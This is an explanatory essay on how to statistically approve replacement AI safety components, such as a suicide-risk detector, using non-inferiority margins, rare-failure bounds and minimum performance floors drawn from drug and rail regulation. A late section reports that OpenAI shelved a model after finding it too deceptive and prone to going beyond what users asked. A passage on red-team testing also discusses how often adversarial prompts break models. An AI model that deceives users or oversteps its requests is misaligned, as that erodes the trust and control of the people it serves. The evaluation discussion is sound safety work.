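Balachandran tested the procedure by replaying data with known answers. At a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of 1,672 audits of harmless updates needed no labels. In the 163 audits where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, the procedure needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. It flagged 98.6% of the updates that made the model at least 2 points worse.

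*Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes a parallel in medicine, a fertility trial in which women had two different tests of their fallopian tubes. The researchers randomized only the women whose two results disagreed, assigning each to treatment based on one test or the other.

For a safety component, approval without labels can be dangerous if the team sets the tolerance as a share of all traffic. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone at risk, and a candidate misses all of these messages but otherwise matches the incumbent. If the incumbent catches 90% of them, the two disagree on 0.09% of traffic, and a 1-point tolerance would approve the candidate with no labels. Balachandran's procedure accounts for errors of unequal severity by multiplying the disagreement rate by the weight of the worst error. If a miss has a weight of 1,000, 0.09% becomes a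 possible loss of 90 points, and people have to review the disagreements.

Labelling only the messages on which the detectors disagree also can't show whether the candidate reaches the floor. It leaves out the 510 messages that both detectors miss, which are more than half of the candidate's misses. To estimate the catch rate, people also have to label a sample of the messages on which the detectors agree.

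The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended text that a person or a model has to judge, because two answers can differ in wording and be equally good. Balachandran tested language models only on classification, using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The guarantee also weakens when traffic changes during the test. In simulations with changing traffic, the interval missed the true average difference in 6% to 16% of runs, instead of the nominal 5%. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the miss rate to 6.5% or less.

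### When the failure is rare

Some failures are so serious that a team hopes to see none. If a failure has probability p and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test shows no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. It is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of the 10,000 test messages crashes the candidate, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is still about 3 in 10,000.

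*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures in service by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. For a service that handles a million similar messages a day, a crash rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300 crashes a day.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to make AI models produce harmful output. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials with no failures, ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through all 520 without failing 59% of the time.

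Comparing two versions is harder still. Kaur calculates that showing a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per version if the two versions are tested on different prompts. An ordinary margin is little use for rare failures, because a margin of 1 percentage point would allow a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to rise to about 1 in 100. For the rarest failures, a team may have to rely on an absolute limit on the candidate's failure rate.

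The rule of three assumes independent cases, and many test sets have fewer of these than their size suggests. If a set consists of groups of 25 paraphrases and results within each group have a correlation of just 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the effective number of cases by 3.4. The 520 prompts would then count as about 150 independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures would rise from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

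Repeating the same prompt doesn't create new independent cases either, but it can reveal failures that happen only some of the time. A prompt that causes a failure in 5% of runs will produce no failures in three runs 86% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs even with the models' deliberate randomness set to zero. Testers should specify whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 that ran 328 prompts five times each and reported four prompts with a harmful response. That gives the failure rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

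The test cases also have to resemble real use. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Real attacks might resemble the benchmarks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

Searching for failures deliberately can provide much more evidence than sampling at random. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts would break an unsafe model in 90% of attempts and an acceptable one in 10%. If the unsafe model failed on 1 random prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, one unsuccessful attempt by the team would be as informative as about 4,400 random prompts without a failure. The 90% and 10% are invented, so a real team would have to measure its success rate on a model known to be unsafe and estimate how often it breaks acceptable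 ones. It would also have to count a hundred prompts by one expert, each building on the last, as a single trial.

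## How large may the non-inferiority margin be?

Any candidate can pass a non-inferiority test if the margin is wide enough. The planning formula shows how much data each margin requires, but not how much loss is acceptable. Drug regulators have worked on that question for decades, and they usually set the margin in two steps.

### M1 and M2

A new drug that does worse than an established one may still be useful, or it may have no effect at all. To rule out a useless drug, FDA's 2016 guidance calls for an estimate of M1, the established drug's whole effect compared with no treatment. If the trial shows that the new drug falls short of the established one by less than M1, the new drug must have some effect. M2 is the largest shortfall that would be clinically acceptable. It can't be larger than M1, is usually smaller, and normally serves as the margin.

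FDA's review of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, shows how a margin is calculated. In the pooled placebo trials, the established drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% confidence bound of 2.1 points. FDA used the lower bound as M1 to avoid overstating streptokinase's benefit. A new drug had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size, and FDA approved the drug.

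Trials of heart drugs customarily require the new drug to keep at least half the effect of the existing one. This is partly because requiring more would usually make the trial too large to run, as FDA acknowledges. Antibiotics have much larger effects, and their trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 percentage points.

FDA is stricter about M1 than about M2. A trial that can't rule out a loss of M1 gives no assurance that the drug works. But if a trial rules out a loss of more than 52% of the effect when the planned limit was 50%, FDA may still accept the result, because the drug clearly has some effect and the 50% limit was a judgement.

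EMA makes a similar distinction in its draft guideline of November 2025. It asks for a statistical justification when the aim is to show that a new drug is better than a placebo, and a clinical justification when the aim is to show that the loss relative to the established drug is acceptable. The public consultation ended on 31 May 2026, and the agency's web page, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, still listed the text as a draft in August 2026.

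### Does the past effect still hold?

Most non-inferiority trials have no placebo group, so M1 has to come from earlier trials. This requires the constancy assumption that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. FDA's example is ACE inhibitors, a class of heart-failure drugs that reduced deaths in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Doctors have since added other drugs to the standard treatment, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect on top of those.

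A software team can avoid part of this problem by running the incumbent on the same cases as the candidate, so it doesn't have to assume that the incumbent still performs as it used to. But replaying those cases can't show what would have happened with no detector, because that depends on what people would have done.

In the suicide-risk example, suppose the company used data from the months before it launched its first detector to estimate that 40% of at-risk messages would lead to help without one. In those cases, the user asks for help or someone else notices. If the chat service has since begun showing a crisis line to anyone who mentions distress, the true figure could now be 70%, and the detector would add much less than the old estimate implies.

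FDA accepts such before-and-after evidence only when the gap is large. The data can support a margin if 10–20% of patients recover untreated and 70–80% recover with the drug, but not if the rates are 40% and 55%, because a change in how doctors define the disease could produce the whole difference. A rise from 40% to 90% is large enough to show that the detector has an effect, but it doesn't give a precise value for M1.

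### Why keeping half the effect is too weak here

The incumbent catches 90% of at-risk messages, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 89.4%. Subtracting the 40% that would reach help anyway from this lower end gives an M1 of about 49 points. (The true effect is slightly larger if some of the messages the incumbent misses also reach help.) Keeping half of M1 would permit a loss of about 25 points.

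A detector that caught only 65% of at-risk messages would then count as acceptable, although it would miss about 3,500 of the 10,000 test messages instead of 1,000. The margin would also be much too easy to meet. An equally good candidate would need fewer than ten test messages for 80% power according to the planning formula, though the formula is unreliable for samples that small.

The same rule gave a margin of about 1 point for reteplase only because streptokinase has a small effect. The detector's effect is more than 20 times as large, so the rule would allow a huge loss. EMA specifically rejects this use of the rule, saying that preserving a fraction of the effect is not in itself a clinical justification and that a large effect does not make a large loss acceptable. FDA likewise says that M2 may have to be stricter when the effect is large, since a trial of reasonable size can then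 show that the new drug keeps more of that effect.

The company could demand a higher fraction, but it couldn't tell from the percentages which one is right. A 2-point margin preserves 96% of the effect, and a 1-point margin preserves 98%.

M1 is still worth estimating as an upper limit on the margin. If 88% of at-risk messages would reach help without the detector, M1 would be only 1.4 points, and a candidate that contributes nothing could pass a 2-point margin.

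### Working from harm

A better way to set the margin is to ask what would happen to people if the candidate really were that much worse. The number of extra messages each year that lead to no help is:

at-risk messages per year × margin × share of extra misses that nothing else catches

Suppose the service receives 100,000 at-risk messages a year, and that 40% of the newly missed messages reach help some other way while the other 60% are not caught by anything else. The last column of the table repeats the number of test messages needed for 80% power at 8.4% churn.

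| Margin | Extra misses a year | No help, if other safeguards catch 40% | No help, if they catch none | Test messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,000 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 580 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| 1 point | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 5,200 |
| 0.5 points | 500 | 300 | 500 | 20,800 |

These are limits rather than forecasts. With a 2-point margin, a candidate that is exactly 2 points worse has only a 5% chance of passing, and most candidates that pass will be less than 2 points worse.

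The 60% is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that other safeguards work as well on the newly missed messages as on at-risk messages in general. The messages that a new detector misses are likely to be veiled ones, which friends and moderators also find hard to recognise. Unless the company has evidence about those messages, it should use the column that assumes no other safeguard catches them. Counting messages could also make the estimate too pessimistic, because one person may send several and the detector needs to catch only one. Counting people would be better if the data allow it.

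The number of added deaths depends on how often an unanswered message ends in a death that help would have prevented. If 1 in 1,000 does, 1,200 unanswered messages mean about one more death a year. If 1 in 100 does, they mean 12 more. The company is unlikely to know which rate is closer, so whoever approves the margin should see the whole range. FDA generally wants a stricter M2 when the harm is irreversible, as death is.

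The margin also depends on what the candidate offers in return. Fewer false alarms might let human helpers respond in ten minutes instead of an hour, which could save people whom the slower service would have reached too late. That gain belongs in the same calculation because it protects the same group. A lower computing bill doesn't belong there unless the company commits the savings to something that protects users, such as more helpers.

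The two regulators disagree about when such gains count. FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with fewer serious side effects or some other advantage. EMA does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason to widen the margin when planning a trial. It wants the sponsor to demonstrate the advantage, then weigh it in the overall assessment of benefits and risks. EMA's approach suits software better because the company can measure false alarms and response times in the same round of testing, so it doesn't need to widen the margin for a benefit it hasn't yet shown.

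A margin based on harm also has to change with the service. If the number of at-risk messages doubles, a 2-point loss affects twice as many people.

### Percentage points or proportions?

An absolute margin is a fixed number of percentage points. A relative margin limits the proportional increase in failures, for example to 20% more misses. For the suicide-risk detector, the two margins are equal because 2 points is 20% of the incumbent's 10% miss rate, but they differ for incumbents with other miss rates.

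| Incumbent misses | Most misses under a 2-point margin | Most misses under a 20% relative margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 48% |
| 10% | 12% | 12% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.2% |

If the incumbent misses only 1%, a 2-point margin would let its replacement miss 3%, three times as many. If the incumbent misses 40%, which is already poor, a 20% relative margin would let the replacement miss 48%.

Harm depends on the number of people affected, which favours an absolute margin. Two more misses per 100 messages do the same harm whether the incumbent missed 1 or 10. But an absolute margin becomes too lax if the team keeps using it while the incumbent improves. Once a detector has achieved a 1% miss rate, a company would struggle to justify going back to 3%, especially if it has since reduced other safeguards.

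Relative margins are also more reliable when conditions change. FDA illustrates this with four hypothetical studies in which a drug always prevents a quarter of treatment failures. If 80% of untreated patients fail, the drug lowers the rate to 60%, an effect of 20 percentage points. If only 20% fail, it lowers the rate to 15%, an effect of 5 points. A 20-point margin based on the sicker patients would be four times the drug's effect in the healthier ones.

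Death rates after heart attacks were falling as care improved, so FDA set the margins for clot-dissolving drugs after reteplase as ratios. For tenecteplase, the established drug for comparison was alteplase, which lowered the risk of death to at most 78% of the untreated risk. To keep half of that 22% reduction, tenecteplase had to hold the risk to at most 89% of the untreated risk. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gives 1.14, so the trial had to rule out a 14% increase in deaths relative to alteplase. The upper bound on the increase was 10.4%, so tenecteplase passed.

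A relative margin for a detector should apply to its misses rather than its catches. If the incumbent catches 99%, a margin of "at most 2% fewer catches" allows the miss rate to rise from 1% to almost 3%.

Relative margins require large samples when misses are rare. For an incumbent that misses 1% of at-risk messages, a 20% relative margin is only 0.2 percentage points. If churn shrinks in proportion to the misses, to 0.84%, the planning formula gives a sample size of about 13,000 at-risk messages for 80% power, compared with 1,300 in the original example.

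A company can declare both an absolute and a relative margin and apply whichever is stricter. The absolute margin and the floor then protect users when the incumbent is poor, and the relative margin protects them when it is good. The relative test needs a confidence interval for the ratio of the two miss rates, because the incumbent's miss rate is also an estimate. In the example, the candidate's 860 misses are 86% of the incumbent's 1,000, and the upper 95% bound on that ratio is about 91%.

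### A margin from a real AI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in breast-cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and two radiologists read only those that scored 10, while one read the rest. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

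The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defines success as an interval-cancer rate at most 20% higher than with two radiologists. The only justification it gives for this margin is the "interplay of number of interval cancers and workload". In other words, the researchers would have accepted some additional missed cancers in return for less work. The registration does not include a calculation of how many missed cancers a given reduction in workload would justify.

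Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. Among about 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below the margin of 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed. It also detected a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) with no increase in false alarms. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, it had cut the number of readings by 44%.

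The 20% margin would have been hard to meet without a real improvement. If both methods had produced 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would have required roughly half a million women, or about 2 million with a 10% margin. The 20% margin allowed about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women screened.

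The margin counted all interval cancers equally, although some are much more dangerous than others. Gommers and colleagues therefore reported the serious ones separately, including 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group and 89 in the control group. This breakdown is useful for any detector, since a candidate could miss the same number of cases as the current detector but miss worse ones.

The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used an absolute margin of 5 percentage points both for detecting cancers and for correctly clearing healthy women. Its management group agreed the margin in advance, and the study describes it as stringent compared with earlier research. In the Swedish control group, a 5-point loss in detection would mean 19% more missed cancers, while a 5-point loss in correctly clearing healthy women would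 more than quadruple false alarms, from 1.5% to 6.5%. Using one margin for both measures is simple, but it can be moderate for one and very lax for the other.

### Are margins arbitrary?

Drug companies complained that FDA's draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively". According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, FDA didn't provide a new definition in the final version. *Review Highlights Gaps in Publicly Funded Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (James, 2024) describes a review of 114 British trials, which generally reported their margins without sufficient statistical justification.

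The critics are right that no calculation produces the margin. The harm table shows how much harm each margin could allow, but someone still has to decide whether 1,200 unanswered messages a year are too many. Some margins are also set only by what the available data could support. EMA calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin because it is achievable when a trial can't be large enough for a meaningful one. It wants sponsors to admit instead that they cannot show what they had hoped to.

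A team that sets no margin is still judging how large a drop to accept. If it releases any candidate that shows no statistically significant drop, its sample size sets a hidden margin. At 8.4% churn, a candidate that is 0.5 points worse has about an even chance of release if the team tests 10,000 messages. If the team tests only 100, a candidate that is almost 5 points worse has the same chance. An explicit margin at least lets other people object to it.

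Declaring the margin in advance prevents the team from fitting it to the result. The Swedish trial's upper bound of 1.18 would be unconvincing if the researchers had chosen a margin of 1.20 after seeing it. They registered the trial three days before enrolling the first woman. A margin declared early can still be a bad one, but critics have time to object before anyone knows the result.

The team can also publish a sensitivity table, which shows how the verdict would change under other margins. For the Swedish trial it would look like this:

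| Margin | Extra interval cancers allowed per 100,000 women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | fails |
| 15% | 26 | fails |
| 20% | 35 | passes |
| 30% | 53 | passes |

A reader who thinks the limit should be 26 additional cancers can see that the trial didn't meet that standard, even though the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the control group. The declared margin should still decide the formal result. EMA warns that when a trial also tests secondary outcomes, drawing conclusions from several margins can raise the error rate unless the plan accounts for it.

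The remaining protection is to give the decision to people who bear the risk. EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, particularly when clinical evidence is sparse. For the suicide-risk detector, these could be crisis counsellors, bereaved relatives and people who have been suicidal. Before the test, the company could show them the harm table and ask each person separately for the largest loss they would accept. Wide disagreement would be a reason to choose a margin near the strict end.

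The company should be required to get their approval. If it can overrule them, or replace them with more lenient advisers, consulting them mainly helps it defend a decision it would have made anyway. Even a well-chosen panel can't consent on behalf of every user, but it can refuse a trade that benefits only the company.

### When the margin should be zero

A margin of zero requires proof that the candidate is better than the incumbent. A 1995 US policy statement, which FDA adopted and still quotes in its 2016 guidance, seems to point toward that standard by calling it essential that a new therapy for a life-threatening disease be "as effective as" the approved alternatives. Yet FDA's margin for reteplase would have allowed up to one additional death per 95 heart-attack patients. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, so in practice FDA has had to choose between accepting some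 possible loss and demanding an improvement.

The right margin for an AI component is zero when a miss can cause irreversible harm, no other safeguard is likely to catch it, and the people at risk gain nothing from the replacement. These conditions hold when a company replaces a working suicide-risk detector with one whose only advantage is that it costs less. The company would save money, but users would lose nothing if it kept the old detector. The case for zero is even stronger if the company replaces the detector every few months, because small losses permitted at each replacement can add up.

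A margin of zero is too strict when the replacement itself protects people, for example by closing a security hole or covering a language that the incumbent can't read. An equally good candidate would fail the test 95% of the time, and users would go without that protection. A small margin based on the harm it would allow is better in these cases.

A company that finds a margin of zero too strict and a margin of 1 point too lax can keep the 1-point margin and also require the candidate's measured catch rate to be at least as high as the incumbent's. With 10,000 messages and 8.4% churn, an equally good candidate meets both requirements about half the time. A candidate that is half a point worse meets both about 4% of the time, but it would meet the 1-point margin alone roughly half the time.

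The candidate in the example doesn't need any of these concessions. The lower bound on its gain is about 0.9 points, so it passes even with a margin of zero, as long as the company looks only at the average over all messages.

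## What is a minimum performance floor, and where does its level come from?

A non-inferiority margin limits only how much worse the replacement can be than the incumbent, so it gives little protection if the incumbent is poor. A floor is a minimum the replacement must meet however the incumbent performs, and no gain elsewhere can make up for falling below it. If the floor for catching at-risk messages is 80%, a detector that catches 72% fails even if it is faster, costs less and raises half as many false alarms. In a weighted score, those gains could outweigh the extra misses. A floor can also block a replacement that would help people on balance, which is a reason to choose its level carefully.

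### The lower bound has to clear the floor

Suppose a test contains only 500 at-risk messages and a detector catches 400 of them, or 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The lower end of the two-sided 95% interval, the bound that FDA normally uses, is near 76.5%. The detector therefore clears a floor of 75% and fails a floor of 80%. (The less strict bound, with a 5% one-sided error rate, is about 77%, which leads to the same verdicts.)

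A detector with a measured rate of exactly 80% fails because the lower bound has to be above the floor, which requires at least 417 catches out of 500. A detector that really catches 78% would pass this test less than 1% of the time. If the company instead accepted any measured rate of 80% or more, that detector would pass about 15% of the time.

A detector needs a larger test to clear a floor when its true catch rate is only slightly above it. With a floor of 80%, a detector that catches 90% needs about 70 messages for an 80% chance of passing, while one that catches 82% needs about 2,900. Running the incumbent on the same messages doesn't reduce these numbers, because a floor test involves only one detector. For failures so rare that the team hopes to see none, the floor becomes a maximum failure rate, and the rule of three applies.

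A floor is also hard to interpret without a description of the test cases, because catching 80% of blatant messages is much easier than catching 80% of veiled ones. The difficulty of the messages can therefore determine whether a detector passes, whereas in a comparison a difficult set lowers both detectors' scores.

The limit on false alarms is a second floor, in addition to the one on detection. The 2018 trial of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, had preset thresholds for both. The threshold was 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears. Measured sensitivity was 87.2% and measured specificity was 90.7%, both above their thresholds. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.8%, so IDx-DR would have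 failed a rule that required the lower bound to reach 85%.

### Deriving a floor from a system target

The best source for a floor is a limit on how often the whole system may fail. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example, an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A camera films the way ahead while the aircraft taxis, and a neural network looks for No Entry signs in each image. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. The derivation has five steps:

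1. Safety analysts judge how serious a faulty alert would be. They rate it as minor, because pilots are also watching for the signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once per 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole, divides this allowance among the parts. Missed signs get 4 in 10,000 flights, a tenth of what the limit permits over a four-hour flight. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 to allow for an average of two signs per flight.
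3. Given the aircraft's top taxiing speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time, the system can check 12 images before it is too late. It confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
4. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the chance of 7 or more misses is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12. Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124.
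5. Pai chooses a stricter limit of 0.1, so the network has to find the sign in at least 90% of images. With p at 0.1, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the allowance.

A floor of 90% per image is enough for a system that has to detect 99.98% of signs because the system gets 12 chances at each one. The floor also depends on the confirmation rule. If the rule required 5 detections to confirm a sign, the network would have to find the sign in about 82% of images to meet the target, compared with about 91% if it required 7. A looser rule also lets more false alarms through. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and admits that the requirements are too optimistic because they ignore them.

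The company with the suicide-risk detector could derive a floor in a similar way. Suppose it decides that at most 12% of at-risk messages may go without any help. If other safeguards catch 40% of the messages the detector misses, the detector may miss up to 20%, so the floor is a catch rate of 80%. If they catch none, the same target requires a floor of 88%. The 12% is still a judgement about acceptable harm, but people can argue about it more easily than about a catch rate.

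### When failures come in clusters

The aircraft calculation assumes that missing a sign in one image doesn't make a miss in the next image more likely. This is false for consecutive frames from the same camera, because fog or glare that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the others.

Suppose that in 1% of approaches, bad visibility makes the network miss 70% of images, and that in the rest it misses about 9.4%. The average miss rate is still 10%, so the network meets its floor. But in bad visibility, the system fails to confirm the sign 88% of the time. Overall, it misses almost 9 signs in 1,000, about 44 times the target. In the worst case, where the network misses either all 12 images or none on each approach, the system would miss 10% of signs.

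Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirements as long as nobody uses it to verify them. Pai is right that the assumption shouldn't be used for verification. The argument for using it to set the requirements is weaker, because a network can meet the 90% requirement exactly and still miss the system target by a wide margin. Pai calls the derived requirements the "tolerable worst-case", but they assume random misses, and clustered misses are worse.

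Pai's requirements also include the original target for whole signs, which is the target to test. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below 2 in 10,000 takes about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign. Testing single images seems to require less testing only if frames from the same approach count as independent. Using a deliberately pessimistic formula, Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points. The normal approximation gives about 6,800. With either formula, the images have to come from thousands of different approaches.

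Chat messages have the same problem. If a detector catches 80% of at-risk messages and its misses are independent, it will miss all three at-risk messages from a user only 0.8% of the time. But someone who only hints at suicidal thoughts in one message will probably do the same in the next two. If the detector can't recognise that person's way of writing, the extra messages add little protection. A company that sets a low floor per message because users send several should first check how often its detector misses every at-risk message from the same person.

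### A sepsis model with a floor and a fixed reference

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a procedure for approving or rejecting each new version of a medical AI model that keeps retraining on fresh data. They demonstrated it in a simulation that produced 11 successive versions of a sepsis model. They used records from 20,336 patients at one hospital and reserved 4,067 of them as a permanent test set. Each version had to have a sensitivity of at least 0.65, meaning it caught at least 65% of the patients with sepsis.

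The procedure also has a fixed reference, the performance of the first approved version, which was a sensitivity of 0.723 in the simulation. Clinicians review any version that falls more than 0.015 below the reference, even if it is well above the floor. The reference therefore works like the starting point for a margin, while the floor would stay at 0.65 however well the first version performed.

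| Iteration | Sensitivity | At or above the 0.65 floor? | Within 0.015 of the reference? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | yes | sets the reference | approve |
| 7 | 0.702 | yes | no | clinical review |
| 8 | 0.697 | yes | no | approve |
| 10 | 0.428 | no | no | reject |

Only iteration 10 was rejected. Afdideh and colleagues had deliberately corrupted its new training data by adding noise and reversing many of the labels, including 80% of the labels that marked sepsis. A hospital monitoring only the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients with sepsis above those without, might have missed the damage, because the AUC had only fallen from 0.922 at the start to 0.912. But most patients with sepsis no longer scored high enough to set off the alarm.

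Iteration 8 was approved even though its sensitivity was 0.026 below the reference, which should have sent it to review like iteration 7. Afdideh and colleagues say it passed every check and don't explain the discrepancy.

They also compare measured values with the limits without accounting for sampling error. They justify this by the large test set and recommend confidence intervals for samples below about 500. But only patients with sepsis count toward sensitivity. If sepsis is as common in the test set as in the first training set (8.8% of patients), the test set contains only about 360 patients with sepsis. The standard error of each sensitivity is then about 0.024, which is larger than the tolerance of 0.015. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for iteration 8 would be almost exactly 0.65, so it would be uncertain whether iteration 8 clears even the floor.

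### Comparative and absolute limits in rail safety

Rail engineers have long used both kinds of limit. European transport regulation includes a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that it requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. "Globally" refers to the total risk, so a new signalling system could increase the risk from one hazard if it reduced the risk from another by at least as much.

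Global Railway Review describes an alternative called minimum endogenous mortality, which puts a ceiling on the risk to any individual. A new railway can meet one criterion and fail the other. If the old railway exposes its passengers to three times the ceiling, an equally dangerous replacement satisfies GAMAB but exceeds the ceiling. If the old railway is at a tenth of the ceiling, a replacement that is five times as dangerous stays under the ceiling but violates GAMAB. A safety component needs a margin as well as a floor because of this second case.

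Comparing a system with a reference system usually takes less information than estimating its risk explicitly. According to *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023), no standards yet exist for the safety functions of automatic trains, so developers have to use one of these two methods. If they estimate the risk explicitly, the probability of an accident that kills one person must be below 1 in 10 million, and that of an accident that kills several must be below 1 in a billion. To calculate these probabilities, developers need data on timetables, brakes, the route, passenger numbers and how often obstacles appear on the track.

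An explicit target is only as good as the failure rates that engineers put into the calculation, and some of those data may not exist. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) limits its analysis of driverless freight trains to speeds up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detectors on faster trains.

### OpenAI's standard for GPT-6.1 Astra

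Developers of the most advanced AI models rarely set limits of either kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. Mature safety-critical industries instead define how much risk is tolerable, based on the likelihood and severity of harm.

OpenAI applied a safety standard to a whole model in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the decision followed concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked it to do. The standard worked as a veto,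 since OpenAI cancelled the release even though it had earlier called Astra state of the art in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity.

It is less clear whether the standard was a floor. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Journal didn't identify the evaluations, so its readers couldn't tell whether Astra scored below an absolute minimum, too far below the previous model, or both.

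### When the incumbent is below the floor

A comparison with the incumbent offers little reassurance if the incumbent itself is not good enough. If the incumbent catches 70% of at-risk messages and the floor is 80%, a 2-point margin would accept a candidate that catches 69%. EU rail rules address this by defining a reference system, the standard of comparison, as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level" (quoted in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, 2025). A human driver can qualify, with performance figures taken from safety records. Long service alone isn't enough, because a detector can run for years without anyone counting what it misses.

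The team should therefore test the incumbent against the floor before comparing anything with it. The result may be unclear, as with the detector that caught 400 of 500 messages. Its 95% interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%, so the data don't show whether it meets a floor of 80%. A candidate with this result fails, because the burden of proof is on the replacement. Switching off an incumbent on the same evidence could leave users with no detector, so the company should keep it running and test it on more messages.

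If both the new version and the one in service are clearly below the floor, keeping the one in service is no longer a safe fallback. Afdideh and colleagues call this the critical state, and it requires escalation beyond an ordinary rollback. Their procedure evaluates the two versions separately, so it can reject the new one and also raise an alarm about the one in service. This happened at iteration 10 of their simulation, but the alarm came from the same corrupted data that had ruined the new version. With so many false labels, even a perfect model would have appeared to fail. A real team that gets this result should check its labels before concluding that the model in service is at fault.

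If the labels are sound, the missing protection has to come from outside the component. In the suicide-risk service, people could read more messages, or the service could show a crisis line at the first weak sign of distress. If the candidate is better than the incumbent, the company might also use it temporarily while it looks for something better. It should then leave the floor unchanged and record that the service is operating below it, because lowering the floor to match the candidate would hide the problem.

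### Floors set at what is achievable

Many floors come from what existing systems can do. The floor of 0.65 in the sepsis simulation matches the sensitivity that published reviews found for sepsis models, but Afdideh and colleagues say a real product would need a formal hazard analysis instead. The accuracy targets that the National Academies describe also depend partly on what is affordable, because designers read them off a learning curve, a graph of how accuracy improves with more training data.

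Some floors are really margins, because they are set relative to a model's score. Afdideh and colleagues also applied their procedure to software that outlines brain tumours in scans, scoring each version by how well its outlines overlapped with those of experts. A model trained on all the available data scored 0.726. They subtracted a tolerance of 0.05 and called the result, 0.676, the safety floor. If that model had scored 0.60, the floor would have been 0.55, even though the surgeons and radiotherapists who use the outlines would still need the same accuracy.

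MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, an early proof-of-concept safety test, shows how much results can differ between the two approaches. It graded most models relative to the best small models then available, but its top grade required safe responses to 99.9% of prompts. Five of the 14 systems tested earned the highest relative grade, and none earned the top grade. MLCommons warned against treating the results as real safety ratings, and said that even a good result would show only that the test had found no critical weakness.

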